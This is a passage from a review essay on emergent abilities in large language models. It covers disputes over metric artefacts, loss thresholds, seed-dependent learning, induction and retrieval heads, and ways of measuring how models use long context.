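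In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately produced sudden jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, made smaller and smaller errors as they enlarged it. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the network seemed to gain the ability all at once. A transformer that identified handwritten characters showed the same effect when it had to get every character in a sequence right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

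Chance may also explain a few apparent jumps in ability. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, scored by about 40 metrics on about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, not the roughly one million given in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" With so many, a few performance curves will jump by accident.

### What partial credit measures

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some jumps in performance vanish under scoring that gives partial credit, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks what 15 + 23 is wants 38, and although 37 may be closer than −2.591, neither answer is useful. Performance on some tasks also jumps under partial-credit scoring. In transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, for example, the loss on the answers has a large kink that breaks the trend.

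In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, its answer is one token away from the right one but wrong by 7,000. They also object to the graph in which small models score above chance, because its logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look like one modest step among many. And they think Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for a jump in BIG-Bench too high. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on the measure used, far below the threshold of 100.

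The arithmetic test also has only four data points, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. This makes it hard to tell a smooth curve from an abrupt one.

Despite using the word "mirage", Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts. They state explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities. A later paper with the same lead author, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), acknowledges findings that the jumps persist on many tasks under continuous metrics.

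### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training, and tested them on 12 tasks. They also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size.

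On eight of the twelve tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 models with less training never rose above chance on these four tasks. So a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens scored above chance on them, while a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens did not.

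The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75 (lower is better). A model that knows nothing about the answers can get that score by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. The early improvement therefore doesn't support Schaeffer and colleagues, because the models were learning to spread their probabilities evenly rather than learning the answers. LaMDA's smooth Brier scores could have a similar explanation.

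A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues write loss as a floor plus a power law in the number of parameters, and solve for the size at which it reaches the threshold η:

$$L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha} = \eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

On some tasks, models below a certain size score at chance and larger models do better, although loss falls smoothly as size increases. Training on more text lowers the loss at every size, so the threshold moves to smaller models. This weakens the claim that small models cannot reason over long texts, since longer training might make up for a lack of parameters. It can do so only partly, because more text does not remove the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters.

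Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually once loss falls below 2.2, so the slope changes at their threshold, but scores don't jump. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokeniser. Average loss is a poor guide to long-text ability because it barely reflects the use of distant clues. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with matching perplexity differed greatly in ability.

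### Easy and hard questions

A score can also stay flat because two opposing trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024) examined 56 models in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, using six multiple-choice tasks with known jumps in performance, including MMLU. They sorted the questions in each task by how well models below the threshold answered them. They then tracked performance on the easy and hard questions separately, using a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option.

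As models grew, their performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while their performance on the easy ones rose, fell, and then rose steadily. Below the threshold, these trends roughly offset each other, so the average score hardly changed. It began to rise at about the scale where performance on the easy questions started improving again.

One hard question in MMLU begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from", and the right ending is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave this ending 18% on average, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which Wu and Lo take to be the answer to the same question without the "doesn't". The small models seem to have learned some of the relevant physics but not how to handle the negation. Wu and Lo suggest that distractions of this kind cause the dip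 on hard questions. For the dip on easy questions, they point to deep double descent, a known pattern in which a network gets worse as it grows, because it fits noise in its training data, and then improves again.

The opposing trends did not appear on three other tasks where models improve steadily with scale, which is what one would expect if cancellation causes the flat stretch. However, the models whose scores determined which questions counted as easy or hard also supply the curves below the threshold, so part of the gap between the groups results from how the questions were sorted.

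Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, predicts the rise in accuracy beyond the threshold but not the threshold itself, though they say it predicts both. They found the threshold by looking at the accuracy curve, which requires models on both sides of it. It was at about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for a set of questions in Persian. The method then fits one curve to the scores of models below the threshold on easy questions and another to their scores on hard ones, extends both curves, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy.

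Wu and Lo's method is better at forecasting the rise in scores. On MMLU, its forecast turned upward as the real scores did, while a standard S-shaped curve did not. But Wu and Lo show this comparison only in graphs, with no measure of error, and they chose the form of their curves after seeing the trends. More flexible curves forecast badly. When they also left out the models closest to the MMLU threshold, the largest remaining model had about 60% of the threshold's compute, and their usual curve for the easy questions no longer captured the trend. A researcher who had only the smaller models and didn't know a jump was near could not have relied on this method to predict it.

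### New, abrupt or unforeseen

The dispute conflates whether an ability is new, whether it appears abruptly, and whether anyone could have forecast it, but these questions can have different answers. In the five-token example, the larger model can do something useful that the smaller one can't. However, only the score changes abruptly, and anyone tracking p could have forecast the change.

Whether an ability is new depends partly on what counts as having it. A model that gets each token right half the time already has a weak form of the skill. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues (2023), who gave 22 tasks to four families of models. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guess on all but two of the tasks. This suggests that the larger models had mainly gained the ability to pick up a task from examples, much as nost had suspected. Berti and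 colleagues also report the view of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) that no curve of scores can show whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers must find a mechanism inside the network that explains it. Researchers have yet to apply that standard to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

The newer evidence goes against the view that sudden jumps in ability come entirely from the choice of metric. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models began to learn the biographies abruptly at a certain size. The jump appeared even in the loss, a continuous measure. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training. The probability they gave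 to the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply from one saved checkpoint to the next. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures.

Wei and Schaeffer were arguing about jumps between finished models of different sizes, not jumps during training. Each model may gain an ability abruptly, at a moment that depends partly on chance, while the share of models that have it by the end of training grows smoothly with size. Sun and Wang (2025), also summarised by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks across thousands of public models. That result is weaker than those numbers make it seem, because pooling models with different training data, and so different thresholds, would blur a jump even if every model family had one.

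*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) favors the metric explanation and proposes a test that could refute it. Researchers would rescore a benchmark with a continuous measure, use the results from models below the threshold to predict where the original score should rise sharply, and compare that prediction with where it did. A jump in the continuous measure would count against the metric explanation.

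If jumps were only a matter of scoring, researchers should be able to forecast them easily by measuring p in small models, extending the trend and calculating when the score will rise sharply. In the 2023 post, Wei reported seeing no substantial evidence that this works. Wei wrote that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with about a thousandth of its compute, but could not predict some other behaviours from models with half its compute.

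Forecasting has improved somewhat since. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which measures success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, so that researchers can extend the trend from small models. It also describes work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who trained small models directly on a task to make the ability appear earlier, and fitted a law to the shift. But such methods don't yet produce reliable forecasts. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that scores on a given task usually follow no predictable law. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for tasks as "substantially noisier and less reliable" than those for loss.

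An ability can also appear abruptly and still be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A simpler mechanism, which looks back one token, forms first. The researchers used the time it formed in each run to forecast when induction would appear, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. The forecasts ranked the runs almost exactly in the order in which they developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The method requires a known precursor, so researchers would have to identify one before they could use it to forecast reasoning over a whole book.

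### What the long-context prediction needs

The long-context prediction requires long-text reasoning to be a new ability, at least in the practical sense that models go from useless to useful at it, but the change can be gradual. The prediction would be right if scores rose steadily with both size and long-text training, and only models with plenty of both scored high enough to be useful, provided someone had defined a useful score in advance. It could also be right even if no one could forecast the size at which this happens, although it is hard to test without such a forecast.

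Zhang's "context grokking" predicts a threshold in context length, so it does require an abrupt change. Baherwani and colleagues offer a little indirect support for the idea that long inputs make learning less smooth. When they lengthened the sequences in an artificial task but kept the number of tokens in each training step the same, the loss fell abruptly instead of smoothly. But they saw this drop while training small networks, not in the reasoning of trained models as their context windows grew.

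Scoring is a particular problem for tests on long texts, because a correct answer often requires several steps to succeed. Suppose that a question depends on five facts scattered through a novel, and that a model finds each one independently with probability p. The chance of finding all five is p^5, so if larger models raise p from 0.5 to 0.9, that chance rises from 3% to 59%. The larger models would seem to have learned to reason over novels when they had only become better at finding facts. Researchers can check for this by also measuring how often a model finds each fact on its own. If those rates account for the full score, no separate long-text ability is needed to explain it. The case for a new ability would be stronger if the smaller models in a family found all five facts but couldn't combine them, while the larger ones could.

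## What changes inside a network when it gains an ability

A test score can show that a model has begun to succeed at a task, but not what the model now does differently. For a few simple abilities, researchers have identified what changed by examining the inside of the network. In most of these cases, the change is in the attention heads.

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work side by side. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and draws most on the values of the tokens whose keys match best:

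$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

w is the weight that token i places on token j, and d is the length of the query and key lists. The weights for each token i add up to 1. All the weights together form the head's attention pattern, which is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens. Nobody specifies these patterns. A head starts with random parameters and widely spread weights, and it develops a useful pattern only if training happens to produce one.

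### A pair of heads that continues repeated text

The best-understood case is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic examined in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it:

| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
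|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record added | none | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

The induction head compares the last token, "cat", with these records. Only "sat" carries the record "cat", so the head places most of its weight there and raises the probability of "sat". Once the model has written "sat", the same procedure gives "on" and then the rest of the sentence. The procedure works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads with repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing English doesn't help.

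A one-layer model can't form induction heads, because the records must be in place before another head can match them. In models with more layers, induction heads formed within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At the same time, the models abruptly became better at using earlier text. The loss on the 500th token of a passage had been less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th, but the gap widened to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

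Induction heads and the ability to use earlier text might appear together because they share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture to blend each token's key with the previous token's key, which gives the model a record of the previous token without a second layer. With this change, one-layer models improved at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner than they had without it. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. They did not remove heads from their largest models, for which they had only about 15 training snapshots in which to see the two changes coincide.

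Induction heads may matter less for few-shot tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) removed different kinds of attention head and found that "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, contributed most to few-shot performance. The two findings are compatible because falling loss along a passage and success on few-shot tasks are different measurements.

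### The same model, trained hundreds of times

Induction heads formed in every model with enough layers, but other abilities depend on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, originally titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Their main tasks tested length generalisation, the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training.

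| | Counting | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Given 5 and 9, write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Add two numbers, writing the last digit first |
| Longest training example | 30 numbers | 35 digits |
| Test length | 60 numbers | 40 digits |
| Training runs per model size | 250 | 200 |
| Widths tried | 64 to 1,024, with 4 layers | 64 to 768, with 6 layers |
| Depths tried | 1 to 8 layers, at width 512 | 1 to 12 layers, at width 512 |

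At many sizes, the runs split between high and very low accuracy. For example, about a quarter of the two-layer counting models failed at length 60, while the rest succeeded. Every one-layer model failed at that length, although all were nearly perfect at length 30.

On the addition task, Zhao and colleagues found that no model generalised well until it had at least three layers and a width of at least 128. Beyond that point, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those runs. On the counting task, as the four-layer models got wider, the share that succeeded fell before it rose again, but the successful models kept getting better throughout.

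A gradual rise in the share of models that succeed can look like a sudden gain in ability, because researchers usually train one model per size. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that a successful model scores 95% and a failed one 5%.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 27.5% | 5% |
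| 3 | 50% | 50% | 5% or 95% |
| 4 | 75% | 72.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 90.5% | 95% |

The average score rises steadily, but no single model scores near 50%. A researcher who trains one model at each of these five sizes has about a two-thirds chance of seeing the score jump once from 5% to 95% and stay there. A second researcher who repeats the experiment may well see the jump at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found real cases of this in the counting task, where one seed produced an abrupt jump across sizes and another produced an almost straight line.

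Their account still includes thresholds. The share of successes jumped when the models went from two layers to three, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum capacity for the task. The two groups remained when the researchers scored the models on continuous measures, so the choice of metric does not explain them.

They also looked for the same split in language. In one experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned English grammar produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Across 80 random seeds per model size, three-layer models clustered around 70% correct, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models consistently applied the English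 rule and scored 100%, but some consistently applied the wrong rule and scored 0%.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained each model 20 times on each mixture of news text and exam questions. Scores on the MMLU exam again fell into clusters. But most of each network was already trained, and the researchers attribute sudden gains on MMLU to learning the answer format, so these runs are weak evidence of how a model first acquires the knowledge or reasoning that the exam is meant to test.

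Scale does seem to make the result of training depend less on the random seed in ordinary language modelling. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions diverged early in training. They later converged again in the larger models, faster as model size increased, but never did in the smaller ones.

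### Learning where to attend

Baherwani and colleagues explain why the seed matters so much. They studied ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies from throughout training: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. One task gave the model a string of numbers followed by the same string with its last number missing. All ten models learned to supply the missing number at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter run, the sudden jump described earlier took the probability of the right answer from near zero to about 0.6, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a post about the study.

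To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the copy saved just after such a jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, without changing the older network's parameters. They did this one head at a time, then combined the 16 heads with the largest effect. The older network recovered most of the improvement. Two of the heads formed the familiar pair, in which one attends to the previous token and the other copies. The older network could already do the rest of the computation and lacked only the right attention patterns.

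The result held for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and predicting the next name in a sentence about John and Mary. In the last task, one head first put much of its weight on John, then moved most of that weight to Mary.

However, each test used a single prompt, and the researchers picked the heads by their effect on that same prompt. A network apparently learns even copying in pieces, since the same model improved on different copying prompts at different points in training. For any two prompts, the sets of 16 heads shared an average of 23% of their combined members, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

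Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks that have one. In one task, a model reads a row of random bits and writes a second row. Each output bit depends on whether a fixed selection of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the model isn't told which bits are in the selection. With 16 input bits and selections of three, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped in steps. Each drop came when the attention heads found the selection for one more output bit.

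Learning which bits are selected looks like a search. The models struggled most with selections of about half the bits, where there are the most possibilities: there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose 3. With 32 bits, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless the selection was a single bit or all of them. The number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation, since there are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits out of 32 and the models barely learned those selections either.

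A model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on selections of 8 out of 16 bits learned the task in under 1,000 steps when given a bias towards the correct pattern. So the obstacle was finding the pattern, and the calculation that followed was easy.

Adding attention heads helped models learn the bit task, and a model with 128 heads, each only one number wide, solved it. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares heads to lottery tickets. Each has its own chance of finding the right pattern, and a larger model holds more tickets. This may explain why scale raises the odds of success, but it covers only some kinds of scale. Adding layers made the same task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it at all. On a second task, where a model also had to infer a rule from the context, models with very narrow heads learned much more slowly.

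### Retrieval heads

The copying tasks above are short. In long inputs, the closest counterpart to the induction head is the retrieval head, which copies relevant information from a distant place in the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) described it in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

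A head earns credit for a token of the hidden sentence if the model writes that token while the head is giving its greatest weight to the same token in the sentence. The retrieval score is the share of the sentence that the head copies in this way:

$$\text{retrieval score of head } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g is the set that head h copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues counted any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In models from four families, with 6 billion parameters and upwards, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified.

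Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Switching off random other heads lowered scores much less. When only some retrieval heads were off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. When all of them were off, the model still wrote fluent English, but its answer was made up.

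Wu and colleagues also switched off retrieval heads in Mistral-7B and tested it on exam questions, school mathematics and questions that require several facts. Losing the heads made little difference when the model answered directly, but its performance dropped sharply when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it overlooked information in the question. Written reasoning therefore depends on retrieval, since each step has to refer back to the problem and to earlier steps. The experiment doesn't show that good retrieval heads are enough for a model to reason.

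Later work complicates the idea of a fixed set of heads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked which heads in Llama-3.1-8B were retrieving at each token. On average 13 heads were retrieving at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Switching off the heads that were retrieving at each step lowered accuracy from 100% to zero as the number switched off reached 20, a far larger effect than switching off the same number from the fixed list. The comparison somewhat favours the changing set, because Lin and colleagues chose those heads for copying the token the model was about to write. Still, the model's usual retrieval heads could not make up the loss, even though several became active in response.

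The evidence on retrieval heads doesn't support the lottery-ticket idea either. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) divided the same attention budget into either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They tested the models on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, at lengths up to 262,144 tokens. With 3 billion parameters, the model with 8 wide heads per full-attention layer scored 51, and the one with 32 narrow heads scored 36. These scores come from one run of each model, which is weak evidence when results vary with the random seed, but models with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same tendency over three runs. Perhaps a head needs a certain width to pick out one passage among thousands, and extra heads help only once they are that wide.

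### Why distance makes an ability late

If gaining an ability means finding a sparse attention pattern, abilities that depend on distant text should be among the last to develop, because there are more places to search. The second artificial task of Baherwani and colleagues supports this. Each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before, however long the rows were. Models learned the task easily with short rows, took longer as the rows grew, and made no progress in 10,000 steps when each row had 512 cells, or about 8,000 tokens for the full sequence. Models given a bias towards the right cells began to improve after about 100 steps at every length.

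In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, in a minimal version of the task and a simplified transformer. *The emergence of sparse attention*, by Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), likewise finds that shorter sequences speed up the learning of sparse patterns, and that repetition in the data does too.

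If a quadratic law held exactly, an induction head would take 10,000 times longer to form on sequences of 200,000 tokens than on sequences of 2,000. Developers avoid most of this extra time because a network can learn the pattern on short text and then use it on long text. Tokui and colleagues pretrained their models on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then trained them briefly on sequences of 262,144. Their 0.6-billion-parameter models with the narrowest heads had an average of four retrieval heads before the training on longer sequences and seven after it, including all of the original four.

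Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Tencent found something similar in a much larger model. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, they extended the context window of an 80-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Of the model's 30 strongest retrieval heads, 24 were still among the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens of training, and after that the list hardly changed from one stage to the next. The heads mainly got better at copying. But the model had already trained with a 32,000-token window, so this result can't show that its retrieval heads came from short text.

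For the long-context prediction, this means that finding a distant fact and reasoning with it could develop in quite different ways. Finding the fact relies on heads that appear early, even in models with well under a billion parameters. Nobody in these studies has identified heads that combine five scattered facts into a conclusion, and such heads may not exist. The Pythia models are small and were tested on elementary tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

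Finding out would be very expensive, because it would mean training the same large model many times. Until someone does so, a single failure at a given size is weak evidence that models of that size can't reason over long texts. If half the training runs at that size would produce a model with the ability, a laboratory that trains only one has an even chance of wrongly concluding that it needs a bigger model.

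## Whether larger models make better use of more text

Success or failure on one task is a crude measure when training runs differ by chance. Prediction error, or loss, is more sensitive because it can reveal a small gain from distant text in a model that can't yet answer questions about that text. But larger models predict nearly all text better, so a low loss on a long passage doesn't show that they make good use of its length. The relevant measure is the gain from context, which is a model's loss when it sees only nearby text minus its loss on the same tokens when it also sees distant text.

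### Ways to measure the use of distant text

The simplest method is to plot loss by position. The thousandth token of a passage has more text before it than the tenth, so a model that uses this text should predict it better. But the later token is a different word and may be easier to predict anyway. Researchers avoid this problem by testing the model on the same tokens while changing how much of the earlier text it sees. They can also keep the length the same and shuffle the distant part, or replace it with text from another book. If shuffling doesn't change the loss, the model is at most using which words occurred in the distant part, not what its sentences meant.

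These measurements usually average over every token, and most tokens don't depend on distant text at all. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed LongPPL, which averages only over the tokens that do. A strong reference model picks them. For each token, the researchers compute the reference model's loss ℓ twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. The set of key tokens K contains those that meet two conditions, with losses in nats:

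$$\ell_{\text{full}}(x_i) < 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_{\text{short}}(x_i) - \ell_{\text{full}}(x_i) > 2$$

In other words, the reference model gives a key token a probability above about 0.14 when it has the full text, and this is more than 7.4 times the probability it gives without the distant part. The model under test, M, then gets a score based on its own loss on these tokens, with the full text available:

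$$\text{LongPPL}(M) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \ell_M(x_i)\right)$$

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a text that opens with "Sarah has a dog named Buddy" and ends, much later, with Sarah playing with Buddy. The reference model gives the final "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 with the full text and 0.1 without the opening. The corresponding losses are 0.22 and 2.30 nats, a difference of 2.08, so "Buddy" is a key token. A token whose probability only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, has a difference of 0.69 and isn't a key token. If the model under test gives "Buddy" a probability of 0.5, the token contributes a loss of 0.69 nats to the average.

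Fang and colleagues tested the two conditions on an artificial task in which the model must look up a number in a long list, where they knew which tokens depended on distant text. The size of the difference alone classified 85.6% of tokens correctly, and both conditions together classified 98.2%. Across nine models, LongPPL had correlations of −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 with scores on three long-text benchmarks (negative because a lower LongPPL is better), while ordinary perplexity was almost unrelated to those scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three other groups who found that ordinary perplexity on long texts doesn't track long-text comprehension.

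The likely reason is that few tokens depend strongly on distant text. In the government reports on which Fang and colleagues computed both measures, fewer than 10% did. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL scores themselves often became unstable, and occasionally enormous, on texts with fewer than ten key tokens.

LongPPL has two weaknesses as a test of the scaling hypothesis. First, a model can predict "Buddy" by copying the name, which retrieval heads can do without any reasoning. Second, LongPPL measures how well a model predicts key tokens, not how much the distant text helps. A larger model might do better on "Buddy" partly because it knows more names for dogs. LongPPL improved with model size in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, but that alone doesn't show that the larger models used distant text better.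 To test that, researchers would also have to measure each model's loss on the key tokens with the distant text removed.

### What early long-range models gained

By 2021 a few transformers could take in 8,000 tokens, four times as many as GPT-3. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested what two of them gained from the longer input. The Routing Transformer, with 490 million parameters, saves computation by sorting tokens into clusters and letting each token attend only to others in its cluster. The Local Transformer was the same network without the clustering. Each of its 22 layers attended to only the previous 256 tokens, but information could travel about 5,000 tokens through all the layers.

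The researchers tested the models on 220,000 tokens from books published before 1919, varying how much earlier text the models saw. The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of earlier text, and the Local Transformer's after about 1,000. The Routing Transformer was better by roughly the same margin at every context length, so most of its advantage came from handling nearby text better.

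Longer context did improve predictions for some tokens. About a tenth of them had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the Routing Transformer kept getting better at predicting these as its context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, it predicted "Chapter V" from a "Chapter IV" heading 2,300 tokens earlier. When the researchers changed that heading to "Chapter V", the model's loss on the next "V" rose by more than 10. Longer context helped more with novels than with magazines and textbooks, up to about 5,000 tokens.

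However, these gains didn't depend on understanding the distant text. Sun and colleagues shuffled the most distant 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens, and overall perplexity hardly changed. Pasting a copy of the passage to be predicted into the earlier text helped a great deal when the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but not at all when it was more than 2,000 tokens back. When the models had to pick the true continuation of a passage from six 128-token candidates, seeing more than 2,000 tokens of the book didn't improve their choices.

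These results fit the claim that small models can't reason over long texts, but they don't show that size was the problem. Sun and colleagues tested no larger model, and only the top two of the Routing Transformer's 22 layers used clustered attention. The 0.6-billion-parameter models of Tokui and colleagues were only slightly larger, yet they developed heads that copy from distant text. The Routing Transformer's design or training is therefore at least as likely an explanation. In earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite, context stopped helping sooner, after 200 words in a much smaller recurrent network and after about 1,000 tokens in a smaller standard transformer. This looks like a trend with size, but the three networks also differ in design.

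Later models gain from far more text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) examined three long-context models as the visible text grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, and their perplexity fell throughout. In almost all settings, each doubling made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict. The tokens that became easier always outnumbered those that became harder. This second finding is stronger evidence of a benefit than the 40% figure, which does not by itself show a reversal of the 2021 result, because any change to the input shifts most predictions slightly, up or down.

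### Gains from context at different sizes

Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss varied with a token's position in passages of 1,024 tokens. For a model of a given size, loss fell roughly as a power law, T^(−p), where T is the token's position, and larger models had larger values of p. Ten times as much preceding text therefore cut a larger model's loss by a larger fraction. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but did worse on later ones.

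Using context takes up some of a network's capacity. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on passages of only eight tokens, and even modest-sized ones predicted the first few tokens better than the largest models trained on passages of 1,024. This somewhat supports the idea that small models lack the capacity for long-range skills, although 1,024 tokens is only two or three pages.

How loss changes with position in the sequence depends on the type of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that loss followed a power law plus a constant for text and for the frames of a video. This pattern did not hold for the pixels of an image, where loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre.

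At Meta, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended the measurements to 32,768 tokens. They took four Llama 2 models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and trained each on 400 billion more tokens in long sequences. For each model they fitted the loss as a function of the context length c:

$$L(c) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)^{\beta} + \gamma$$

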